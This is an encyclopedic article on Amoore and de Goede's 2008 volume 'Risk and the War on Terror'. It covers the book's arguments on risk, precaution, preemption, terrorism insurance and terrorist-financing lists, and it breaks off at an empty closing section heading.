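# "Risk and the War on Terror" (2008), edited by Louise Amoore and Marieke de Goede

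## The book and its place in security studies

*Risk and the War on Terror* is a collection of essays on the use of risk assessment in the military, legal, financial and border measures that the United States and its allies took against terrorism after 11 September 2001. Its contributors argue that rating people, payments and journeys by risk was a way for governments to exercise power as well as measure danger. Routledge published the book in the spring of 2008. Its editors were Louise Amoore, then Lecturer in Political Geography at Durham University, and Marieke de Goede, then Senior Lecturer in European Studies at the University of Amsterdam.

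The volume has a foreword by the anthropologist Bill Maurer, an introduction by the editors, and twelve chapters in four parts. Part I, "Risk, Precaution, Governance", is about risk as a method of government. Part II, "Crime, Deviance, Exception", is about crime policy, terrorist financing and the suspension of ordinary law. Part III, "Biopolitics, Biometrics, Borders", is about the control of movement. Part IV, "Risks, Tactics, Resistances", is about artists and immigrants who mock or evade these controls, and it includes Mark Salter's conclusion. The editors dedicated the book to Richard V. Ericson, who wrote its third chapter and died in 2007.

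### The demand to "connect the dots"

The book grew out of an argument about the use of data in security. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, found that US authorities might have stopped some of the hijackers if they had made better use of the hijackers' travel patterns and of information already in government databases. Fox News's summary of the "operational failures" the panel identified included the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA had linked both men to al-Qaeda, but no agency put them on a watch list until late August 2001. Officials also failed to share information that tied al-Mihdhar to people involved in the bombing of the USS Cole in Yemen in October 2000. Both men later boarded the aircraft that struck the Pentagon. The Commission recommended, among other remedies, a network for sharing information across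 government bodies.

"Connect the dots" became the common phrase for this task. One agency already suspected the two hijackers, but the programmes that followed reached far beyond known suspects. Governments began to search everyday bank transactions, airline passenger lists and welfare records with techniques that companies had developed to study shoppers and detect fraud. Amoore and de Goede (2021) later described the Commission's finding, in *Datawars*, as retrospective speculation. In their account, the belief that the attacks resulted from a failure to use available data made the later programmes possible.

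Amoore and de Goede first set out their case three years before the book, in *Governance, Risk and Dataveillance in the War on Terror* (2005), which compared the policing of money with the policing of people. ("Dataveillance" is the monitoring of people through the records they leave.) They described how the scrutiny of financial transactions had become preventive, with banks trying to detect attacks before they happened. They also examined border control through US VISIT, a programme for screening and registering foreign visitors, whose main contract the Department of Homeland Security had awarded to the consulting firm Accenture in 2004. They argued that society had come to see its problems as matters of risk management, and doubted that the world had simply become more dangerous. They added that companies in the growing homeland security market had an interest in promoting this focus on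 risk.

The article claims that risk-based methods shift risk onto marginal groups. For example, a bank reduces its own exposure by closing the account of a migrant who sends money home, and the migrant suffers the consequences. The article also claims that the effectiveness of these methods against terrorism is questionable. Both claims recur in the later book. They are independent, since a programme could catch terrorists and still treat migrants unfairly. Researchers can study who loses accounts or misses flights, but it is harder to establish whether these methods work, because an attack that never takes place leaves little evidence of what prevented it.

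The publisher's description of *Risk and the War on Terror* lists five questions for the contributors:

- How do techniques for managing risk travel from commerce, environmental policy and policing into the War on Terror?
- What concepts best explain the appeal to risk?
- Do these changes amount to a shift from sovereignty to governmentality, from discipline to risk, and from geopolitics to biopolitics?
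- What happens to the populations that officials label "risky" or "at risk"?
- Where do the practices leave gaps, and where might people resist them?

### Risk, uncertainty and the vocabulary of government

The book's starting point in economics is Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty, which Maurer (2008) recalls in the foreword, *Rusing Risk*. Knight defined risk as a possible harm whose probability someone can calculate. If 1,000 of an insurer's 100,000 drivers crash each year and a crash costs $5,000 on average, the expected cost is 0.01 × $5,000, or $50 per driver, and the insurer can set a premium accordingly. Uncertainty is a future to which nobody can assign a probability, usually because there is no series of similar cases to count. Knight attributed profit to uncertainty alone.

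On this definition, an attack on the scale of 11 September counts as an uncertainty, not a risk. Officials nevertheless spoke of terrorism risk, scored it and acted on the scores, so the book also uses the word in a second sense. Aradau and van Munster (2008) argue in the first chapter, *Taming the Future*, that identifying a risk differs from recognising that the future is uncertain. Calling something a risk organises reality so that somebody can intervene in it now.

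That idea, like most of the vocabulary in the question about sovereignty and discipline, comes from work inspired by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. A sovereign rules a territory by command and punishment. Discipline trains individuals to meet a known standard, as in a school or a barracks. Foucault used *governmentality* for the reasoning and techniques authorities use to steer people's conduct, often without forbidding anything. An insurer, for example, steers drivers by charging careful ones less. Researchers who adopt the term therefore often study forms, categories and scoring rules, and ask what these lead people to do.

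*Biopolitics* is Foucault's term for power over the life, health and movement of populations, while geopolitics concerns states and their territory. Border control involves both. A border guard defends a state's territory, but a system that fingerprints and sorts millions of travellers also manages a population. In *Biometric borders*, Amoore (2006) treated the fingerprint-and-database border as a case of what the political scientist William Walters, later a contributor to *Risk and the War on Terror*, had called the biopolitical border. Amoore observed that consultants and government departments were already using the phrase "biometric border" freely, but that nobody had critically examined how they were using it.

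The *exception* is the suspension of ordinary law by a government that claims necessity. The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave the idea its best-known form by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. Many writers on the War on Terror took as their standard example the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where the United States held prisoners without trial after its invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Amoore and de Goede noted that forty of them were still there in the spring of 2021.

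*Securitisation* is the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, who became known as the Copenhagen school, developed the concept in the 1990s. In their model, a speaker with authority declares that something, such as immigration, endangers the existence of a state or a nation. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the government can take extraordinary measures that it could not otherwise justify. The theory explains how an issue becomes a security problem without the analyst having to decide how dangerous it is. Some security scholars disliked this and wanted the concept of threat to keep an objective core.

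### The field in 2008

Securitisation theory was one of the main approaches in critical security studies, which examines how something comes to be treated as a security problem and with what effects. The theory focused mostly on public speech and dramatic breaks with normal politics. Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, looked instead at the daily routines of police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and private security firms. In a 2002 article on immigration, he argued that these professionals both respond to threats and determine what counts as a risk. On this view, a database entry can make a traveller into a security problem without any minister making a speech about it. Much of what Amoore and de Goede had studied in 2005, such as transaction monitoring and visitor registration, was routine work of this kind. Scholars disagreed about how the routine use of risk relates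 to securitisation and to the exception, and the book's contributors took different positions.

Another group of scholars started from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that modern societies produce dangers they can neither control nor insure against. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen's *The risk society at war* used Beck's idea to build a new theory of strategy, arguing that the old way of matching means to ends no longer suited Western security policy. In *(In)Security Studies, Reflexive Modernization and the Risk Society*, M. J. Williams argued that policymakers had once faced fixed, quantifiable threats but now had to manage diverse and shapeless risks, which pushed them to act earlier. This literature nearly reverses Knight's terms, because it treats threats as quantifiable and uses "risk" for much of what he called uncertainty. The claim that terrorism risk is incalculable, which is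 commonplace in Beck's terms, is therefore close to a contradiction in Knight's. Aradau and van Munster rejected Beck's account and proposed a Foucauldian one instead.

The book also brought together geographers, criminologists, anthropologists and political scientists to write about the war on terror. Four years later, Karen Lund Petersen's *Risk analysis* (2012) noted that students of risk and students of security had, until recently, had little contact. Security was studied in International Relations, and risk in sociology, economics and the natural sciences, until terrorism and climate change gave both groups a common subject.

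The phrase in the book's title soon went out of official favour. Heng and McDonagh's *After the 'War on Terror'* (2010) reports that in March 2009 the Obama administration told senior Pentagon staff to stop using "Global War on Terror". Researchers nevertheless continued to study terrorism as an object of risk management. Heng and McDonagh's paper is about the "risk-based governance of terror", and a standard reference work on critical terrorism studies later included a chapter on the same theme, Mavelli's *The Governmentality of Terrorism* (2016).

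### Reception

Independent journal reviews of *Risk and the War on Terror* are hard to find. The publisher selected the three endorsements that circulate with the book, and all are warm. Michael Shapiro of the University of Hawaii called its coverage "extraordinary", and Tony Porter of McMaster University praised its account of the harm that risk technologies do. In the most informative endorsement, Elspeth Guild of Radboud University Nijmegen picked out the growth of state access to personal data, the use of those data for risk analysis, and the arrival of the precautionary principle in policing. That principle comes from environmental policy and holds that lack of proof is no reason to delay action. Guild thought all three developments challenged the idea of liberal democracy.

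Criticism of the surrounding literature is easier to find than criticism of the book itself. *We're All Terrorists Now*, a hostile review of the then-new journal *Critical Studies on Terrorism*, concluded that the critical approach added nothing to the understanding of terrorism besides "pedantry and obscurity". Some of the book's vocabulary is open to the charge of obscurity, but the charge that it adds nothing fits less well, since the editors' claims about marginal groups and effectiveness are clear enough to dispute with evidence. In *The 'War on Terror' is Weird*, Managhan (2020) is more sympathetic, agreeing that the war was a set of practices premised on risk but arguing that the dominant critical frameworks fail to capture its excess and uncanniness.

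In *Critical security research and the war on terror*, Jarvis and Lister (2024) examine whether politicians and journalists came to agree with the critics. They begin with how narrow the debate once was. Barbara Lee was the only member of Congress to vote against the resolution for military action in Afghanistan in 2001, and letter writers called her a traitor. When Britain's Law Lords ruled in 2004 against the detention of foreign nationals without charge, *The Sun* labelled them "Loony Lords". By the twentieth anniversary of the attacks, which coincided with the fall of Kabul, *The Times* was declaring the war lost. George Conway, a moderate Republican commentator, suggested that reinforced cockpit doors had perhaps been the most effective measure.

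Jarvis and Lister identify four arguments that moved from critical scholarship into the mainstream: that military force works badly against terrorism, that the money would have done more good elsewhere, that the language of war distorts policy, and that governments exaggerated the threat. They are cautious about how deep the change goes, suggesting that mainstream regret is greatest where Western states and their citizens suffered the losses and extends much less to drone strikes or counter-extremism programmes.

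Jarvis and Lister's article concerns the wider critical literature. It mentions neither *Risk and the War on Terror* nor its editors, though its first note cites a 2007 article by Aradau and van Munster, who build on that article in their chapter of the book. None of the four arguments is about bank records, passenger data or the sorting of travellers. The closest is the doubt that the spending was worthwhile, which overlaps with what Amoore and de Goede wrote about effectiveness in 2005. Jarvis and Lister list surveillance and intelligence-sharing separately, among the structures built after 2001 that they doubt could ever entirely disappear.

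## Risk as a way of governing an uncertain future

The first chapter of *Risk and the War on Terror* is a reply to Ulrich Beck, who divided modern history into two phases. In the first, industrial societies concentrated on producing and distributing wealth, and treated accidents and pollution as side effects that experts could calculate and insurers could compensate. In the second, which Beck called the *risk society*, calculation and compensation no longer suffice. The damage from a reactor accident or a changing climate crosses borders, lasts for generations and may be irreversible, and nobody can predict it from a record of similar cases. Beck added that a society enters this second phase only when people become aware of such dangers and begin to fight over them politically.

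After 11 September 2001, Beck extended the theory to terrorism and compared the attacks with the Chernobyl reactor disaster. He argued that insurance against such events was impossible and that governments could only "feign control over the uncontrollable". He predicted that private companies would refuse to bear the cost of future attacks, so the neoliberal programme of privatisation and deregulation would give way to state power. He also hoped that shared danger would weaken the rule of experts and move decisions into public debate across national borders.

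### The reply to Beck

In *Taming the future*, Aradau and van Munster object to what Beck concludes from the fact that nobody can work out the odds of a catastrophic attack.

Aradau and van Munster hold that calling something a risk is a way of organising reality. If so, nothing is a risk until somebody treats it as one. Their article *Governing terrorism through risk* (2007), on which the chapter builds, gives the example of muggings, which become risks through the ways authorities learn about them, think about them and try to manage them. A police force, for instance, turns a series of robberies into a risk when it maps them and sends patrols to the worst streets.

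Aradau and van Munster then observe that governments and companies act on supposedly incalculable dangers by gathering intelligence, screening passengers, fighting wars and selling insurance. They think Beck dismissed all this as pretence without looking at it closely. In their view, researchers should ask how the authorities act, with what tools, and with what effects on the people concerned. Whether the measures succeed matters little to this inquiry. They argue that techniques for controlling the future always fail, and that each failure creates demand for new techniques and more knowledge. This plausibly explains how security programmes grow, but it also means that no failed programme could count against the theory.

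They call their object of study a *dispositif*, Foucault's word for a working combination of ideas, institutions, laws and techniques aimed at a problem. Accident insurance for workers, for example, needs a law that makes employers contribute, an actuary's tables, a doctor's certificate and the idea that workers should share one another's misfortunes. English-speaking scholars usually keep the French word because "mechanism" and "apparatus" suggest something more uniform.

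### From prudence to precaution

Aradau and van Munster describe a series of dispositifs, whereas Beck's history has a single turning point. They draw on the French scholars François Ewald and Jacques Donzelot, who studied how insurance became a method of government.

Nineteenth-century liberals expected individuals to deal with misfortune themselves. A prudent person took care and avoided harming or burdening others. This did little for the industrial poor. Workers in republican France had political rights but no property, and the freedom to look for work did not lift them out of poverty. Compulsory insurance addressed this problem without changing the relation between owners and employees. It treated accidents as a normal part of factory work and paid injured workers from a common fund, so they no longer had to sue, or take to the streets as the workers of 1848 had done.

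With the rise of neoliberalism, people again had to buy some of this protection privately. The criminologist Pat O'Malley called this the "new prudentialism", in which people must calculate their own risks and buy cover on a market. The American law professors Tom Baker and Jonathan Simon described a move from "spreading risk" to "embracing risk".

The precautionary principle began in German environmental law in the early 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle. Its best-known international form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Precaution differs from prudence because a government taking precautions acts without the kind of knowledge that a prudent householder can draw on about fires and burglaries.

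In this account, older methods survive alongside newer ones. Precaution is "grafted" onto insurance, and the same government can pay accident benefits, encourage people to buy private insurance and invade a country to prevent an attack.

### The double infinity

Insurers normally rely on losses being roughly predictable. If a company insures 10,000 houses and about 20 burn down each year, at a cost of $200,000 each, it expects to pay $4 million a year. It must therefore charge each owner $400, before expenses and profit. It can keep a reserve for a bad year, when 30 fires would cost it $6 million.

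Insurers cannot tell from a unique attack how often such attacks will happen or how large the loss could be. A pessimist who expects one $100 billion attack in ten years would charge $10 billion a year for cover, while an optimist who expects one $1 billion attack in a thousand years would charge $1 million. Insurers have no long record of similar attacks to show which estimate is better.

Aradau and van Munster call this combination of limitless damage and limitless uncertainty the "double infinity" of risk. They adapted the phrase from Ewald, who had written of dangers too small to insure, such as those in food, and dangers too large to insure. In their 2007 article they add that the double infinity came out of a contest over how to represent terrorism and is not intrinsic to it.

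"Infinite" is a figure of speech, since even the losses of 11 September were finite. If officials take it literally, any preventive measure seems justified, because expected loss is probability multiplied by damage, and even a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite damage gives an infinite expected loss. But a preventive war might also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, and the same calculation would then rule out the war, so someone still has to decide which catastrophe to count.

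### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Beck's prediction about insurance offers a good test of the dispute, and at first it held. Standard commercial policies covered terrorism before the attacks, as Hemenway (2026) recalls in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*. Afterwards insurers began to exclude it. Construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover (Insurance Journal, 2026). An official of the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, testified that insurers and reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) had decided terrorism was "not an insurable risk at this time".

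Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. According to InsureReinsure's *Congress moves to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act until 2034* (2026), commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, customers may decline it, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses after an attack. The Treasury pays only if its Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and the losses reach a threshold. Insurers bear a deductible and a share of the losses above it. Because Congress divided up the loss in advance and made payment depend on an official's decision, the scheme can run without anyone knowing the probability of an attack.

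Aradau and van Munster stress that Congress meant the Act to last only while the industry built a private market. They also describe how reinsurers repackage catastrophe risks as investments. In a typical deal, investors earn a high return if no catastrophe happens and lose their money if one does. The reinsurer can find a price that investors will accept without knowing reliably how often catastrophes happen. Aradau and van Munster conclude that private firms still insured dangers that Beck thought they would abandon.

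The later history of the Act supports only part of this reading. *Crapo joins bipartisan group of lawmakers to introduce legislation*, a statement from Senator Crapo's office in favour of another extension, says that when the Act lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically and terrorism cover became effectively unavailable across the country. Even allowing for the senator's interest, this account suggests that the private market still depended on the state twelve years after Congress set out to make it independent.

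The Act remains in force until the end of 2027, and no attack has ever triggered it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both chambers of Congress voted in 2026 to extend it to 2034. However, their bills differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The Senate's version was on the House schedule for 8 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings and Procurement*).

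As Beck expected, private insurers refused to carry the risk of terrorism alone. But they have sold terrorism insurance with a public guarantee for more than twenty years, so the risk was never unmanageable. The guarantee also does not look like the end of neoliberalism, since Congress used public money to keep a private market open.

### Acting without proof

Most measures in the War on Terror aimed to prevent attacks rather than compensate for the damage afterwards, as insurance does. Aradau and van Munster call the reasoning behind these measures *precautionary risk*. Officials start from the worst case they can imagine. Because the damage would be serious and irreversible, they consider compensation inadequate and no level of risk acceptable. The burden of proof then shifts to the suspect. Aradau and van Munster write that terrorism suspects detained in the British prison of Belmarsh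 had to prove they were harmless, almost regardless of how strong the evidence against them was. That evidence could be as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels.

Precaution also widens surveillance. An insurer sorts customers into groups with known accident rates, but the official report on the London bombings of 7 July 2005 found the four bombers "unexceptional". If officials cannot identify likely bombers by profile and will accept no risk, they have a reason to watch everyone. Aradau and van Munster expect this general surveillance to add to racial profiling rather than replace it.

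"Zero risk" is an exaggeration as a description of policy. A government that accepted no risk of terrorism would have to close its airports. The Rio Declaration asked only for cost-effective measures, a condition that is dropped when the aim is to avoid catastrophe whatever the expense. The 2002 Act doesn't fit the description well either, because Congress assumed that some attacks might succeed and arranged to share the cost. Precautionary risk is more convincing as an account of how leaders defend particular decisions, and Aradau and van Munster's best evidence is a speech Tony Blair gave in March 2004.

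Blair conceded to critics of the invasion of Iraq that intelligence is not hard fact, then asked whether they would "prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong". Opponents of such a decision normally dispute the knowledge behind it. They questioned the evidence on Iraq's weapons, and the sociologist Charles Tilly pointed out that small groups could not easily find the money and training for another 11 September. These arguments are weaker against a leader who has already admitted that the knowledge is uncertain and treats this as a reason to act.

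This is the main reason Aradau and van Munster call precaution "depoliticizing". Another is speed, because urgent decisions tend to move from courts to administrators. They also think precaution and neoliberalism together leave economic inequality unchallenged. Social insurance had a similar effect earlier, when it turned a dispute over exploitation into a question of compensation. Beck, by contrast, had expected catastrophic risk to open up politics.

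The claim is too strong if it means that opposition becomes impossible. Blair was replying to opponents, and in 2004 the Law Lords ruled against detention without charge in a case concerning the Belmarsh prisoners. A weaker claim, that precaution changes what critics have to prove, is consistent with both cases. Critics have to show that the evidence is poor and also that acting on it wrongly would do more harm than waiting.

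### Globalisation, cancer and crime

Two other chapters look for the sources of the War on Terror outside security policy. In one of them, *Spatial Imaginaries*, Larner (2009) examines economic globalisation and the war together. Aradau and van Munster cite her earlier book with William Walters, *Global Governmentality* (2004), as a study of globalisation in Foucault's terms.

Ideas about globalisation affected how people explained the attacks. Al-Qaeda gave no clear reason for choosing the World Trade Center, and the most influential early explanation was that the towers symbolised globalisation. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, whose theory of strategy builds on Beck, concluded that the West had "made its own fear al-Qaeda's reason". Managhan quotes this remark in *We all dreamed it* but finds that Rasmussen still treats the fear as a response to real structural dangers.

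In the book's fourth chapter, Jonathan Simon, who had written with Baker on embracing risk, starts from the American habit of declaring war on social problems. He treats George W. Bush's "war on terror" as the latest attempt to use the metaphor of war to enlarge federal power, especially the president's. The habit may date from 6 January 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt, just re-elected to a third term, asked a largely pacifist country to reorganise its government around a coming conflict.

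Later wars of this kind changed American government in different ways. The "war on cancer" of the 1950s and 1960s helped create what lawyers after 1970 called environmental law. Lyndon Johnson's "war on poverty", combined with federal orders to desegregate schools and open up housing, helped finish off the party machines that had run the cities. The "war on crime" greatly expanded federal law enforcement and led to mass imprisonment.

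Aradau and van Munster trace precaution against terrorism to German environmental law. Simon finds that the Americans had built their own environmental law partly on a war metaphor, so ideas about war and environmental protection influenced each other. Simon's examples also make the war on terror look less inevitable, because a war on cancer and a war on crime leave behind very different institutions.

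Simon's article *American nightmare* treats crime as the closest model for the war on terror. Simon argues that Americans quickly accepted a war that pushed aside international law and human rights because they had spent decades learning to see themselves as potential victims of violent crime. Middle-class suburbs already advertised surveillance and the exclusion of strangers as selling points. In *A history of fear-based governance*, Simon (2010) adds that policies based on fear often make citizens give up too much for too little in return. Simon's account explains public consent better than a theory of precaution can, but it applies mainly to the United States. Britain also detained suspects without charge, and Simon himself regards the American use of the war metaphor as distinctive.

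### Disputes over the theory

Beck's position is closer to Aradau and van Munster's than their chapter suggests. In a 2000 essay, Beck claimed to be "both a realist and constructivist", meaning that dangers exist but that culture determines which of them a society treats as risks. Aradau and van Munster acknowledge this but find it insufficient, because Beck still assumes that real dangers exist before society constructs them as risks. The disagreement is real but narrow, since both sides think that societies select their risks and reject the idea that officials simply measure them.

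Critics of the war can still use Beck's ideas. Spence (2005), in *World Risk Society and War Against Terror*, draws on them to argue that governments fought a global risk in the outdated language of national security and sovereignty. Spence argues that this marginalised reasoned negotiation of risk and made terrorism worse, a conclusion close to Aradau and van Munster's complaint about depoliticisation.

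Both camps use their terms loosely. Beck defines risk as a way of dealing with hazards, then on the same page writes of "risks and hazards" as if they were the same kind of thing. In 2008, Aradau, van Munster and Luis Lobo-Guerrero distinguished threats, which authorities try to destroy, from risks, which authorities manage as possibilities. But they conceded in a note that managing a threat also means managing a possible future.

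This looseness weakens the reply to Beck. When Aradau and van Munster write that authorities make terrorism "calculable", they include speculation, gambling and qualitative judgement. In Knight's sense of the word, nobody has calculated anything, and Beck could agree. The dispositif also covers war, surveillance, insurance, the integration of immigrants and action against antisocial behaviour. It is hard to name a security measure outside it, so the label alone explains little about why a government chose one measure over another.

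Calling risk a construction also leaves open how large the danger is. French legislators constructed the work accident as an insurable risk, but machines still injured people. Aradau and van Munster say they are not concerned with whether terrorism can be controlled. Their analysis can therefore show that a government reasoned from the worst case, but not that the worst case was unlikely. Tilly's point about money and training is relevant to how likely it was, as figures on past attacks and foiled plots would be.

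Managhan objects that the theory obscures the people in charge. The 2007 article repeatedly describes a logic or a dispositif as governing, and it attributes a "quest for knowledge" to the war itself. This makes invasions that particular leaders ordered, for motives that may have included fear and ambition, look like the output of a rational system, which is much how those leaders would have wanted them to look. Managhan proposes treating precautionary reasoning as a tactic of war, driven by desires and anxieties that people partly hide from themselves.

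Such motives are hard to document, as Managhan admits, but the criticism of the 2007 article does not depend on them. Blair took Britain into Iraq and then defended the decision as a precaution. It is impossible to tell from the speech alone whether precaution was his motive or his excuse.

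## Preemption and the suspension of ordinary law

Officials also used reasoning like Blair's about Iraq against individuals, such as travellers, foreign residents and bank customers. *Preemption* means acting against people or events because of what they might become, before an offence or an attack takes shape. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary criminal law, which requires the prosecution to prove what a person has done.

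### One suspected plot, four responses

Suppose the police learn that a foreign student has bought a large amount of a chemical that bomb-makers use. The student also sends money to a charity in a war zone. The authorities could respond in several ways:

- Prevention: detectives find messages that name a target and a date, and they arrest the student for conspiracy. They know roughly what would happen and how to stop it.
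- Precaution: nobody knows whether anyone will misuse the chemical, but the damage could be grave, so the government restricts its sale to everybody.
- Preemption: detectives find no plan, but the government cancels the student's visa or freezes the student's bank account anyway.
- Preparedness: the city assumes that some attack will eventually succeed, whoever carries it out, so it trains ambulance crews and rehearses evacuations.

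Stockdale (2011), in *Thinking Through Pre-emptive Security*, distinguishes preemption from prevention and deterrence by what the decision-maker knows. Prevention and deterrence depend on some established knowledge, such as who the enemy is or what punishment the enemy fears. Preemption starts where that knowledge is missing, so the decision-maker has to act on what they imagine might happen.

The line between precaution and preemption is less clear. Aradau and van Munster's "precautionary risk" covers much of both, and Amoore's *Risk before Justice* (2008) describes preemptive security as the precautionary principle brought into a new field. She contrasts it with methods that try to prevent or predict an event. In her account, preemptive systems let people keep moving while officials sort them by risk.

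Military lawyers use the words differently. For them, a preemptive strike responds to an imminent attack, while a preventive war responds to a more distant danger. The Bush administration called its policy preemptive, although its case against Iraq better fitted the lawyers' definition of preventive war.

### The case for acting early

The official case for preemption is that an attack could be catastrophic and proof of a plot may come too late to stop it, so the state must act on suspicion. The Bush administration warned that if the state let threats "fully materialize", it would have "waited too long".

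Officials supported this with examples. In December 2006 Stewart Baker, an assistant secretary of homeland security, defended passenger screening by citing the 9/11 Commission's point about the hijackers' travel records. Michael Chertoff, the department's head, gave the European Parliament a more striking example in May 2007. In June 2003 an inspector at Chicago's O'Hare airport had used passenger data to pull a man aside for questioning. Officers found his answers unsatisfactory, took his fingerprints and refused him entry. American investigators later found the same prints on the steering wheel of a vehicle that a suicide bomber had used to kill 132 people in Iraq.

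An official can fairly say that no court would have convicted the man in 2003, and that refusing a visitor entry is a small harm compared with so many deaths. Foreign visitors generally have no right to enter the United States, and border officers have always turned people away without proof of a crime.

The claim about catastrophic harm is sound for an attack like that of 11 September, but most terrorist attacks kill far fewer people. Officials can also exaggerate the danger by ignoring its probability. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that the Bush administration followed a "one per cent doctrine", treating a one per cent chance of catastrophe as a certainty. If the one per cent estimate is right, a government that follows this rule a hundred times will act needlessly about 99 times. That may be acceptable if it only asks a few extra questions at an airport, but it is much harder to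 justify if the government imprisons people or invades countries.

The claim that proof comes too late is only partly true. Criminal law already punishes conspiracy and attempts, and the police can arrest on reasonable suspicion, so the state can act before a bomb explodes. The attacks of 2001 are also an awkward example, because the CIA had already linked al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi to al-Qaeda. Stopping them would have required agencies to share what they knew, which would have been prevention in the terms used above.

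Even if both claims hold, they don't settle how severely a government may act, for how long, or who checks the decision. Chertoff's example supports a modest measure, an interview followed by a refusal of entry. It doesn't show that in 2003 the man was planning to attack the United States, and refusing him entry did not save the people he later killed in Iraq. Amoore observes that Chertoff used evidence from a crime scene to lend authority to a decision that officers had made when there was no crime scene.

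Officials also have uneven incentives. One who admits a future bomber may face a public inquiry, but one who turns away a hundred harmless visitors will probably never hear of the mistake. This helps explain why careful people make preemptive decisions, and it is also a reason to have somebody else review those decisions.

### The power of imagination

The 9/11 Commission named a failure of imagination as the most important failure before the attacks. In the concluding chapter of *Risk and the War on Terror*, Salter sees a danger in relying on imagination to prevent further attacks. Stockdale quotes his view that preemption "prioritizes the power of imagination over the power of fact". Richard Ericson's chapter quotes a related remark by Richard Clarke, Bush's former counter-terrorism chief, that "those with the darkest imaginations become the most powerful".

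Stockdale develops the point into a theory of the "sovereign imagination". When nobody can verify the future, the severity of the disaster a leader imagines matters more than its likelihood. This gives leaders more discretion and reduces the influence of public debate, much as Aradau and van Munster argued about precaution.

De Goede's *Beyond risk* (2008) connects this official habit with popular culture. The media scholar Richard Grusin had coined "premediation" for the way news media and entertainment companies present many possible futures. De Goede treats premediation as a security practice that uses the language of risk but goes beyond it.

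Imagining disasters is a normal part of planning. A hospital that rehearses for a bombing needs a scenario, and it can benefit from the rehearsal without the bombing ever happening or anyone being accused. Salter's criticism has more force when officials use a scenario to justify detaining a particular person, because the detainee cannot produce evidence that an imagined event was never going to happen.

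### Ericson's counter-law

Ericson, a Canadian criminologist, called the result a "state of preemption". His chapter builds on *counter-law*, which he set out in *Crime in an Insecure World* (2007). Counter-law is the use of law and surveillance to weaken existing legal protections that get in the way of preempting harm.

Preemption suspends ordinary law in two ways. First, new laws, or new uses of old ones, remove safeguards such as the presumption of innocence or the right to see the evidence. Second, authorities build or extend surveillance systems that bypass the same safeguards. For example, a police officer may need a judge's permission to search a house but not to consult a commercial database that reveals much the same information.

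Britain is an example of the first form. After the Law Lords ruled against detaining foreign suspects without charge, Parliament replaced detention with control orders in 2005. These let the home secretary impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors, on the basis of reasonable suspicion and partly secret evidence. The government obeyed the ruling but still restricted suspects it had not put on trial.

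Counter-law, Ericson's term, differs from Schmitt's exception because legislators write it and judges apply it. The term is useful for that reason, but it can be stretched too far, since every new police power reduces somebody's protection and some such powers are reasonable. Anyone who uses the term to criticize a statute has to name the safeguard the statute removes and explain why that safeguard mattered.

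### Freezing money on suspicion

The campaign against terrorist financing shows how preemption works from day to day. De Goede covers it in a chapter of the book, *Risk, preemption and exception in the War on Terrorist Financing* (2008). In a companion article, *The politics of preemption and the War on Terror in Europe* (2008), de Goede questions the common belief that Europe opposed American preemption and relied on the rule of law instead. Asset freezing is good evidence for that doubt, since the European Union kept its own terrorist lists.

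The work usually begins in a bank, where software compares customers' names with official lists and searches their payments for unusual patterns. If the software flags a transfer, an employee reviews it and may ask the customer for an explanation. If the employee is still suspicious, the bank reports the transfer to a national financial intelligence unit, which can pass the report to the police or the intelligence services. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. When the book was published, American rules required a bank to report a transfer if it knew, suspected or had reason to suspect a link to crime, even if it did not think a crime was probable.

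International standards let banks decide where to look for terrorist financing. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money, took on terrorist financing after 2001. Heng and McDonagh say it told banks to concentrate on the greatest risks and examine higher-risk customers more closely. It drew up its 2007 guidance with banks, including JPMorgan Chase, and bankers' associations. Private employees therefore make many of the first judgements about who is suspicious. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report but rarely punish it for reporting too much, so a cautious bank has reason to report doubtful cases or close the accounts.

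Listing is separate from reporting and harsher, since a report may lead to nothing. In September 2001 President Bush issued Executive Order 13224, which allowed the US government to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists and their supporters and barred Americans from dealing with them. Paul O'Neill, then treasury secretary, later explained that because the government froze the money without confiscating it, "the threshold of evidence could be lower and the net wider". Amoore cites de Goede's objection that a freeze can limit a person's life in much the same way as detention.

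The United Nations had its own list, which began with sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and soon covered al-Qaeda. Any member state could propose a person, company or charity to a committee of the Security Council. The state had to give reasons but could keep the evidence secret. Once the committee agreed, every member state had to freeze the target's assets and impose a travel ban. Until 2008 the UN did not formally notify the people it listed, and some found out when a cheque bounced or a cash machine refused their card.

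Youssef Nada, an Egyptian-born businessman, went on the list in November 2001. He lived in a small Italian enclave surrounded by Swiss territory, so the travel ban confined him to it. Swiss prosecutors investigated him and closed the case in 2005 for lack of evidence, but he stayed on the list for years afterwards. The committee had never accused him of a crime that he could disprove. Dick Marty, who investigated the lists for the Council of Europe, called such treatment a "civilian death penalty". Nada complained that he did not even know whom he could speak to.

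Some people on the lists, including members of a Dutch extremist group, had hardly any money to freeze. This weakens the claim that every listing was meant to cut off funds, although small sums can pay for an attack.

### How a listing can be challenged

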